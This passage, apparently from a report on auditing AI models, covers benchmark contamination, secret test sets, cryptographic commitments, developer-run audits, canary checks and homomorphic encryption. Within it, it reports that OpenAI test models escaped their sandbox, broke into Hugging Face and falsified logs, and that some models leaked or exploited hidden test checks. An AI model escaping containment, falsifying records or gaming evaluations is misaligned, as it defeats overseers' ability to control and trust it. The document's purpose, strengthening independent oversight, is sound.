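*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presented unusually direct evidence of this in November. The researchers gave four openly available base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let each model continue writing after its answer. Some then wrote out the next questions in the benchmark with the correct answers, none of which were in the input. Two of them reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from a programming problem.

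The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any answer options and the reference answer. By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorised 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base had memorised 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. However, the method misses anything that a model has memorised but doesn't happen to write out.

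Contamination can extend to the hidden parts of a test. Qin and colleagues also examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks come with automatic checks meant to be hidden from the model. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges given. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden checks enforce. When the model was solving tasks normally, an automatic judge found that it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

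In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that the industry stop using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, partly because of contamination, and use SWE-Bench Pro instead. But OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A regulator that replaces a contaminated benchmark therefore needs to check the quality of the new one, which is harder for outsiders if the questions are secret.

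Testing with new material can reduce contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents a system that generates new questions automatically. When three leading models were asked to guess hidden parts of questions, as a test for memorisation, they succeeded much less often on the new questions than on existing benchmarks. But as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out, a recent publication date alone doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated. A new exam question may closely resemble an old one.

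The regulator can also alter familiar questions. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison that used 89 programming tasks and modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the modified tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks could have been harder, which would explain some of the drop, so a result like this justifies further investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

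### Why secret test sets wear out

Keeping the test questions secret is the obvious defence against contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, publishes models' scores and a few sample questions but keeps its test set private. Prevention matters because, as the paper notes, contamination can't be undone even when it is detected.

When a regulator tests a model through the developer's API, the developer receives a complete copy of the questions. A survey cited in *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) found that 42% of the research papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers had used services whose terms allowed the company to train on conversations. In total, they may have given away 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks, apparently without meaning to. A regulator can forbid the developer by contract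 from training on its questions, but it can't easily check that the developer complies.

The regulator can instead have the model run outside the developer's systems. If the weights are public, the regulator can run the model privately on its own machines. Otherwise, it needs a neutral intermediary that both sides trust. Even a test set that no developer has received directly may leak. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted benchmarks can get into training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains its model on another model's outputs.

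Developers can also exploit test scores, even if the questions never leak. Suppose a regulator passes any model that fails no more than 20 of its 1,000 questions. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 such versions and their results vary independently, at least one has about an even chance of passing. The developer can then sell that version, although it is no safer than the others. A developer that gets detailed scores can improve its chances further by keeping the changes that raise its scores, gradually fitting the model to the hidden questions. The regulator can slow this process by limiting submissions and reporting only a pass or fail.

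Secrecy also leaves other kinds of contamination untouched. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five kinds and argue that a private test set prevents only the direct kind, in which the test items themselves get into the training data. The other four are:

- **Derivative:** the model has read the source from which someone wrote the question. A private medical test based on published case reports has this problem from the start.
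- **Temporal:** the question asks for a prediction, but the answer became known before the model finished training.
- **Distributional:** the question is new but follows a familiar pattern. Models that do well on new word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web or reading a file left on the test computer.

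The distributional kind is probably the most serious for the weapons test. A developer that knows roughly how the regulator's specialists phrase their requests can train its model to refuse that style without seeing any of the 1,000 questions. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand on a set of changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as different names or irrelevant details, and reporting the scores with and without them.

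Acquired contamination mostly concerns models that can use tools. The regulator can cut off internet access and read records of what the model did, but a sufficiently capable model may get around these measures. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

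### Committing to the model before choosing the questions

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on a known audit set scored under 30% on fresh data. An audit can therefore be technically sound and still reveal almost nothing about how the model performs in use.

Their remedy is to have the developer send the regulator a commitment to its finished model before the regulator draws its audit set. The regulator then draws the set at random, independently of the model and its training data. Finally, the developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the standard on that set, which the developer had no chance to prepare for.

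Let *t* be the permitted error rate, δ a margin and *n* the number of questions. The regulator passes the model if its observed error rate is at most *t* + δ. The researchers prove that the probability of failing a model whose true error rate is within *t*, or of passing one whose true rate is above *t* + 2δ, is at most 2*e*<sup>−2*n*δ²</sup>.

For example, with a limit of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the regulator would pass models with observed error rates of up to 3% and could be confident that their true rates were no more than 4%. With 40,000 questions, the chance of either mistake is at most 0.07%. With 10,000 questions, the regulator would need a two-point margin for the same confidence. With only 1,000 questions and a one-point margin, the formula's upper bound on the chance of a mistake is above 1, so it provides no assurance.

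The formula requires so many questions because it has to work for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where random samples vary most. When failures are rare, an exact calculation like the one behind the 12-failure pass mark needs far fewer. A safety regulator may also prefer that stricter mark, since the researchers' version resolves uncertain results in the developer's favor.

The main drawback is that the regulator needs new questions for each audit. The developer normally sees the audit set during the proof, so it could prepare its next model for the same questions. Public benchmarks are unsuitable because the developer knows them before it commits. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering fresh data regularly, testing continuously on users' data, or hiding the questions with encryption. Gathering fresh data may be practical for loan applications, which arrive every day, but specialists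 would have to write each new set of weapons requests.

The method also can't correct a badly chosen sample. If the regulator draws its questions only from Utah, the result may not hold for California, even if the developer committed to the model first.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested commercial face recognition software on photographs that developers can't see. According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), these include visa photos, mugshots, webcam images and selfies. In 2018, NIST tested 127 algorithms from 45 developers, mainly on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. The following year, it used more than 18 million images to compare the performance of nearly 200 algorithms across demographic groups.

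The developer has to give NIST a working copy of its software but not the source code. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets out the rules for one of the tests, which checks whether two photos show the same person. The developer sends a compiled library, a file that a computer can run but people can't easily read, and NIST runs it on its own machines. The software may not exchange data with anything outside the test, so the developer can't collect the photos. It must also give the same output for the same input, regardless of what it has processed before. If NIST catches a developer breaking these rules, it can stop testing all of that developer's software and mention the violation in its published reports.

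NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) requires NIST to protect developers' software as confidential business information, use it only for the test, and not pass it on without permission. Developers must accept that NIST will publish all the results under their names. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), they can usually submit new software only once every four months, which limits how quickly they can learn from their scores.

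This is good evidence that a public body can keep a large test set secret while many competing companies take part. But it doesn't show that customers get the version NIST tested, because the agreement allows developers to submit software that isn't on sale or in use anywhere, such as a prototype.

The arrangement would also be harder to apply to a leading chatbot. NIST tests the software as a black box, but it holds a runnable copy, which has to include whatever the model learned in training. Chatbot developers are trying to avoid handing over such a copy. A large language model also needs several specialised chips, whereas the 2017 rules allowed about one second to process a photo on a single processor core.

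### Synthetic data from the developer

Secret photographs work for NIST partly because it has access to so many real ones. A regulator that doesn't know who a lender's customers are may need the lender's help. P2NIA, the scheme that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose, gives the regulator a protected version of the developer's own data:

1. The regulator tells the developer how many records it wants and which group it is concerned about.
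2. The developer runs its model on real customer records and adds the model's decision to each one.
3. It chooses a way to protect the customers, either by randomly altering the records or by training a program to generate artificial ones with similar statistics.
4. It uses that method to produce the requested number of records.
5. It sends them to the regulator.
6. The regulator calculates the fairness gap.

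The regulator never queries the model or sees a real customer's record. The developer doesn't need to maintain an API for the audit, and there are no secret questions for the developer to steal.

A developer can hide individual decisions by altering some at random, and a regulator can still estimate the average. Suppose a model approves loans for 60 of 200 women, or 30%. Before releasing each decision, the developer keeps it with probability 3/4 and reverses it with probability 1/4. The expected share of reported approvals is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 40%. The regulator knows the probabilities, so it can estimate the original rate as (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30. Someone who sees only the released decisions can't be sure whether any particular woman was approved. The noise also makes the estimate less precise, raising its standard error from about 3.2 percentage points to 6.9.

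P2NIA measures this protection with differential privacy. Removing one person from the data may change the probability of any released result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so a smaller ε means more privacy. In the loan example, the factor for the released decision is 3, so ε is ln 3. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the scheme on two standard datasets about people's incomes. Their estimates of the fairness gap were accurate when ε was large and less accurate when it was smaller. In their main comparisons they set ε to 10, a weak guarantee that permits a factor of about 22,000.

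The paper also compares P2NIA with a rather weak alternative, an auditor who invents applicants by choosing each characteristic at random, with every value equally likely. A real regulator could use census data, which would probably give better results, but the California experiment shows that even real data can mislead if it comes from the wrong place.

The more serious problem is that P2NIA relies on an honest developer. The developer chooses the records, runs the model and produces the file, and could make the reported decisions look better at any of these steps. Luck and colleagues therefore list P2NIA among the schemes that a malicious developer can defeat. P2NIA's synthetic records solve the problem of unrepresentative test data, but the regulator cannot independently check that they describe the real model or its real customers.

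## Having the developer run the audit

With P2NIA, the regulator has to trust the developer's file. The regulator can gain some control by writing the audit program itself. The developer then runs the program on its own machines, using the private weights or data, and sends back only the result. This arrangement, called remote execution with approval, lets outsiders ask questions about customer records, chat logs or training data without seeing them. However, the developer still operates the computer that produces the answers.

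### The procedure

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how this works with PySyft, the organisation's open-source software. The developer puts the private data on a server, along with a mock version that has the same structure but invented contents. A lender's mock file, for example, would have the same columns for age, sex, income and loan decision as the real one, filled in for fictional customers. The regulator writes and tests its program on the mock file.

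| Step | What the regulator sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer loads the private data and publishes a mock version | The mock version | Everything on the server |
| 2. The regulator writes a program and tests it on the mock version | Its program and the mock results | Nothing new |
| 3. The regulator submits the program | Nothing new | The program, including any questions or search terms |
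| 4. The developer approves the program or asks for changes | The decision | Nothing new |
| 5. The developer runs the program on the private data | Nothing new | The full result |
| 6. The developer checks the result and releases some or all of it | The released result | Nothing new |

The developer reviews the program because an unreviewed program could do anything with the data, such as copy out every customer's record. Some leaks are harder to spot. Suppose the regulator asks how many of 200 women got a loan, and later asks the same about 199 of them, leaving out one applicant. If the answers are 60 and 59, the regulator knows that she got a loan. Each total is harmless by itself, so the reviewer has to check each request against earlier ones or add random noise to the totals.

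OpenMined compares remote execution with two older arrangements. At the US government's statistical research centres, an approved researcher enters a secure building without any electronics, works on the data there and leaves without the results. A government employee reviews the researcher's code, runs it and sends on the output. The other arrangement is an API, which can be used from anywhere but only for the kinds of question its builders anticipated. Remote execution also works at a distance, and the auditor can ask any question the owner approves.

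Having the developer run the audit is also cheap. The model runs unencrypted, at its normal speed, on machines that already run it, so the method works for the largest models. Putting 1,000 audit questions to a chatbot takes about as much computing as answering 1,000 similar questions from customers. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since someone has to write the program and someone else has to review it.

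The method can also reach internal data, which a regulator needs for many of the questions it can't answer with outside data. A program could calculate a lender's approval gap over every real applicant in the past year, so the regulator wouldn't need test applicants who resembled the real ones. Other programs could search training data or run the same tests on a series of checkpoints. OpenMined adds that the developer's data doesn't include some effects on users, such as whether a film streaming service's recommendations kept someone awake. Other organisations may hold data on such effects and could approve programs in the same way.

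The arrangement is much less suitable for secret tests. If the regulator puts its 1,000 weapons requests into the program, the developer can read them all during the review. Even search terms that aren't secret give the developer advance notice of what the regulator is looking for. Meta's reported behaviour with its Ad Library shows how a company might use that notice.

### Trials on private data

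OpenMined worked with Dailymotion to let outside researchers study the video site's recommendations. Dailymotion ran the researchers' approved code and gave them the output. The researchers had to trust Dailymotion to load the right records and run the code on them unchanged.

OpenMined and EleutherAI's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial with a language model's training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, hosted a private collection of over 200,000 documents. Most came from public datasets of web pages and example answers, but the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied some unpublished documents with a lot of sensitive biological information. An outside evaluator wanted to know whether the collection contained material on the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus or respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), three fairly harmless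 biological agents that stood in for more dangerous ones.

The evaluator's program used TF-IDF, a standard search method that gives a document a high score for a word that appears often in that document but rarely in the collection as a whole. The program flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary of the results.

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant (precision) | Share of relevant documents that the search returned (recall) |
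|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

These results are good enough for a search to show that the collection contains material on an agent, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the collection has none. If a collection held three documents about RSV and the search had an independent 60% chance of finding each, it would miss all three about 6% of the time. If the collection held only one, the search would miss it 40% of the time. Better search terms, or software that searches by meaning, might reduce these misses.

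The partners could calculate recall only because they already knew which documents were dangerous. A regulator searching a company's real training data wouldn't know that, so OpenMined and EleutherAI advise evaluators to measure how well a search works before they run it remotely.

The trial didn't test whether the host was honest. OpenMined and EleutherAI left it to future work to find a way to confirm that the evaluation ran as specified on the promised data. EleutherAI had no commercial product at stake and no obvious reason to cheat, but a developer whose model might lose its licence would have a reason to.

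### How few answers a developer must change

In the lending example, the developer needed to misreport only two of 400 decisions to hide an excess gap of one percentage point (0.01). As Godinot and colleagues show in their proof, changing one decision moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group. In this example, that is half a percentage point.

Unbalanced samples are even easier to manipulate. If the 400 applicants are 360 men and 40 women, changing the decision for one woman moves the gap by 2.5 percentage points, so a single false answer would be enough.

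A regulator can try to catch false answers with canaries, which are audit questions whose true model output it already knows from another source. For example, it might have put the same application to the lender's public website beforehand. If the developer changes the answer to a canary, the regulator will notice. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of this as

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

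where *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number of answers the developer changes and *k* is the number of canaries. The remaining term, *q*, is the probability that a canary looks like an ordinary question to the developer, who would otherwise know to leave it alone.

Suppose the regulator includes five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, and the developer changes two of the 400 answers. Then *qm*/*n* is 0.8 × 2/400, or 0.004, and the regulator's chance of detecting the changes is 1 − 0.996<sup>5</sup>, or about 2%.

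The regulator can improve its odds a little by choosing canaries whose answers the lender would want to change. The lender gains only by refusing men whom the model approved or approving women whom it refused, which leaves 212 answers worth changing. If all five canaries are among those, the chance of detection rises to nearly 4%. Adding canaries also helps, but the number needed is impractical. Even if the developer could never recognise a canary and chose at random which two answers to change, the regulator would need 311 canaries among the 400 questions for a 95% chance of catching it, and so would already have to know most of the answers.

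Canaries work much better against large manipulations. If the model's true gap is 15 points and the limit is five, the developer has to change 20 answers. Five canaries would catch this about 18% of the time, and 50 would about 87% of the time. A protocol by Godinot and colleagues, described in a later section, forces the developer to make more changes by hiding the audit set in a larger pool of questions.

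These checks fail if the developer releases only the final gap, because the regulator then has no individual answers to compare with its canaries. The program could report the canary answers separately, but the developer would see in its review which questions were canaries. An aggregate is therefore the safest result for customers' privacy but also the easiest to falsify. As a compromise, the developer could commit to the full list of answers and then reveal the few that the regulator picks.

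The regulator can also use canaries to test a developer's search of its training data. It can check whether the search finds a long, unusual passage that the model has already reproduced word for word.

### The investigation at OpenAI

Investigations that rely on a developer's records and staff have similar weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To investigate how the models had behaved, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

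The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, on seven questions agreed in advance:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement ruled out examining whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also ruled out examining how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would probably want answers to most of these excluded questions.

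OpenAI supplied all the evidence. The researchers could ask for more data but could not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts of what the models had done and thought. They learned on their second visit that OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for models that had used an unauthorised message board where the attack was coordinated.

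To check whether the new set was complete, they used a copy of the message board that OpenAI had also given them, with over 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the model that had written each one. From this they estimated that the models in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it, because many were missing short stretches. The check would have exposed large gaps in the transcripts, but not material missing from both the transcripts and the copy of the board.

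The investigators also couldn't query the main model in the attack, an internal prototype. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could read what the model had done, but couldn't test what it would do in other circumstances.

Many of the transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, so the researchers had AI agents analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The agents made some serious mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. METR found no specific case of them lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

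OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

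Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach, and note that the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR's team didn't see that report before publication and didn't check its claims.

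The investigation produced good evidence about how the models behaved, largely because OpenAI cooperated and kept supplying data. It produced much less evidence about OpenAI's conduct, which the company had excluded from the investigation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. The report has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October, relying entirely on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback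 didn't change their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably have overestimated the monitoring, even if everything in that version was true. The reviewers could have been misled in the same way, because they couldn't tell what Anthropic had left out of the internal report.

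METR had far more access for its November review of a different part of the report, which covers the risks of AI automating AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

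The public and internal versions of the report also gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

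Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell when they can't check the evidence. METR (2026) had taken another useful precaution in May, when it published both the original and updated versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences between them.

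A regulator might agree to keep a developer's evidence confidential, but it should be able to choose its own questions and shouldn't need the developer's permission to publish its verdict. The European Commission is in a stronger position than METR because it can compel access.

### Making false results easier to catch

A regulator can ask the developer to repeat part of the audit. Simply rerunning the program mostly catches accidents, because a dishonest developer can send the same false answers twice. A more useful check is to have the developer commit to all 400 answers first, and then have an inspector choose 100 at random and watch the developer rerun them. If the developer changed two answers, this has about a 44% chance of exposing at least one. For a small lending model, the inspector might as well have all 400 rerun.

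Runs are harder to repeat with chatbots, which usually generate text partly at random. The developer would have to record the settings that control this randomness, and the inspector might still need to allow for small differences between machines. The inspector also needs some assurance that the machine is running the right model, since a substitute would give consistent answers too.

Having staff on site helps with more than repeat runs. The researchers who visited OpenAI also learned how the company had selected its data, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

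SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also questions METR's independence, because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a substitute for a regulator, but they are weaker objections to embedding officials who have a legal right to be there. A government would still need to find enough qualified people without close links to the industry.

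Investigators can use retained logs to reconstruct an incident. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to record incidents of misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. But someone has to search the logs properly, and even a company that wants to find problems can miss them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding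 anything else as severe. No outside team could easily have searched that many transcripts, which is an argument for having developers run such searches, but Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts only because it was preparing data for an outside organisation.

Logs can also be wrong. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts it examined at OpenAI contained records that the models had deliberately falsified, although the cases it found were small and obvious. Most entries also lacked exact times, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct with the time and computing power available. A developer could make later tampering detectable by sending the regulator a commitment to each batch of logs as it is created, but this wouldn't help if an entry was false from the start. Full logs would also leave a record of the regulator's questions on the developer's machines.

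Written statements can cover matters that no program checks, such as whether the developer has described its tests accurately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to a list of questions before the release of GPT-5 made METR more confident that its own results weren't misleading. Such answers are more credible when the law penalises false ones, as the Californian and EU rules do.

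How well a fine deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a lender gains €1 million by passing an audit and keeps the money even if the regulator later discovers the deception. With the five canaries, which detect the deception 2% of the time, the fine would have to exceed about €50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. With the observed rerun of 100 answers, a fine of about €2.3 million would be enough.

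## How homomorphic encryption computes on hidden numbers

A developer that runs an audit on its own machines can normally read every question. With homomorphic encryption, the regulator creates a secret key and a matching public key, encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer. The developer runs its model on the encrypted questions, using its unencrypted weights, and gets encrypted answers that only the regulator can read.

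In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry (2010) compares homomorphic encryption to a locked box with gloves built into its side. A jeweller who doesn't trust her workers locks gold in the box, and they use the gloves to make a ring without being able to take anything out. She then unlocks the box and removes the ring. The comparison is imperfect because the workers can see the gold, whereas the developer can't see the regulator's numbers.

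### Adding two encrypted numbers

The scheme in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (Paillier, 1999) is simple enough to work through with small numbers. Suppose the regulator wants the developer to add 3 and 4 without learning either number.

The regulator picks two secret prime numbers, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, *n* = 35. All calculations are modulo *n*² = 1,225, so each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,225. The scheme also needs a public base *g*, for which *n* + 1 = 36 is a convenient choice. The secret key is λ, the smallest positive number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1, which is 12.

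To encrypt a number *m*, the regulator picks a random value *r* and calculates

*c* = *g*<sup>*m*</sup> × *r*<sup>*n*</sup> mod *n*²

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Secret number, *m* | 3 | 4 |
| Random value, *r* | 2 | 3 |
| 36<sup>*m*</sup> mod 1,225 | 106 | 141 |
| *r*<sup>35</sup> mod 1,225 | 18 | 607 |
| Ciphertext (the product of the two rows above, mod 1,225) | 683 | 1,062 |

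The developer receives 683 and 1,062 and multiplies them to get 725,346. It then divides the product by 1,225 and sends back the remainder, 146.

To decrypt it, the regulator uses a function that subtracts 1 and divides by *n*, written *L*(*u*) = (*u* − 1)/*n*:

1. It raises the ciphertext to the power λ. 146<sup>12</sup> mod 1,225 is 491, and *L*(491) = 490/35 = 14.
2. It does the same with the base. 36<sup>12</sup> mod 1,225 is 421, and *L*(421) = 420/35 = 12.
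3. It divides 14 by 12 modulo 35, which means finding a number that gives a remainder of 14 when multiplied by 12 and divided by 35. That number is 7, because 12 × 7 = 84 = 2 × 35 + 14.

The method works because multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so 36<sup>3</sup> × 36<sup>4</sup> = 36<sup>7</sup>. The random values combine into 6<sup>35</sup>, which becomes 1 when the regulator raises it to the power 12.

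The random values keep the developer from guessing the encrypted numbers. With *r* = 3 instead of 2, for example, the number 3 encrypts to 642. If 3 always had the same ciphertext, the developer could encrypt every likely number with the public key and look for a match. This matters for audits because a developer may have a good idea of what the regulator will ask.

Anyone can factor 35 and work out the secret key, so real keys are thousands of bits long. A LinkedIn system for measuring fairness uses a 2,048-bit *n*, which has more than 600 digits, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026).

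### From sums to any computation

Paillier's scheme can also multiply a hidden number by a known one. Suppose a lender's secret formula gives two points for each unit of income and three for each year in the applicant's current job. The regulator encrypts a test applicant's income of 3 as 683 and their 4 years in the job as 1,062. The lender calculates 683² × 1,062³ mod 1,225 = 817, which the regulator decrypts to 18, the same as 2 × 3 + 3 × 4.

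But if the lender requires at least 15 points for approval, it can't check whether the encrypted 18 meets that threshold. It also can't multiply two encrypted numbers. Such a scheme, which cryptographers call additively homomorphic, is enough for totals and weighted sums but not for running a language model.

A fully homomorphic scheme can carry out any computation using only addition and multiplication. This is possible because computer programs consist of operations on bits, which are zeros and ones, and these operations can be written as arithmetic. For two bits *x* and *y*, "*x* and *y*" is *xy*, "not *x*" is 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" is 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that fully homomorphic encryption might be possible, but they couldn't find a secure scheme. Gentry published the first one in 2009.

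The main obstacle was noise, the small random error that many schemes add to hide a message, which grows as the computation proceeds. Gentry explains this with a simple scheme for encrypting single bits. Suppose the secret key is 101. The regulator encrypts a 1 by adding a small odd number, the noise, to a random multiple of 101. It encrypts a 0 the same way, but with a small even number. To decrypt, it finds how far the ciphertext is from the nearest multiple of 101 and checks whether that distance is odd or even.

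For example, 3 + 7 × 101 = 710 and 5 + 4 × 101 = 409 are both encryptions of 1. Their product is 290,390, which is 15 more than a multiple of 101. Since 15 is odd, the product correctly decrypts to 1, but the noise has grown from 3 and 5 to 3 × 5 = 15. Multiplying by a third encrypted 1, with noise of 7, increases the noise to 105. This is more than 101, so the regulator finds a distance of 4 from the nearest multiple and wrongly decrypts the result as 0. Real schemes use far larger keys, which leave room for more multiplications but don't remove the limit.

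Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, reduces the noise before it gets too large. In the jewellery comparison, the gloves stiffen after a minute, but the ring takes an hour to make. The jeweller therefore gives the worker a second box with the key to the first one locked inside. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the first box into the second, unlocks it using the second box's gloves, and continues making the ring.

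In an audit, the regulator would give the developer an encrypted copy of the secret key, which the developer would use to run the decryption procedure as an encrypted computation. Decryption removes the old noise, and because it takes place under encryption, the developer never sees the message. The procedure also adds some noise, so bootstrapping only works if decryption is simple enough to add less noise than it removes. In the most convenient version, the regulator encrypts the secret key with its own public key. Gentry says that this leads to no known attack on most schemes, but that its safety is typically hard to prove.

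### CKKS

Most work on encrypted language models uses CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its four inventors' initials. Cheon, Kim and colleagues designed it in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* for calculations that don't need exact answers. They put the noise after the digits that matter and treat it as another rounding error.

Suppose the regulator wants to multiply 0.36 by 0.5. It first multiplies each number by a scale of 10,000, giving 3,600 and 5,000. Encryption adds a little noise, so the ciphertexts might hold 3,602 and 4,999. The developer multiplies the ciphertexts to get an encrypted 18,006,398, which includes the scale twice. It then divides by 10,000 and rounds, a step called rescaling, which leaves 1,801. The regulator decrypts this as 0.1801 instead of 0.18. Cheon and colleagues prove that, over a long calculation, CKKS loses at most one more bit of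 precision than ordinary computer arithmetic.

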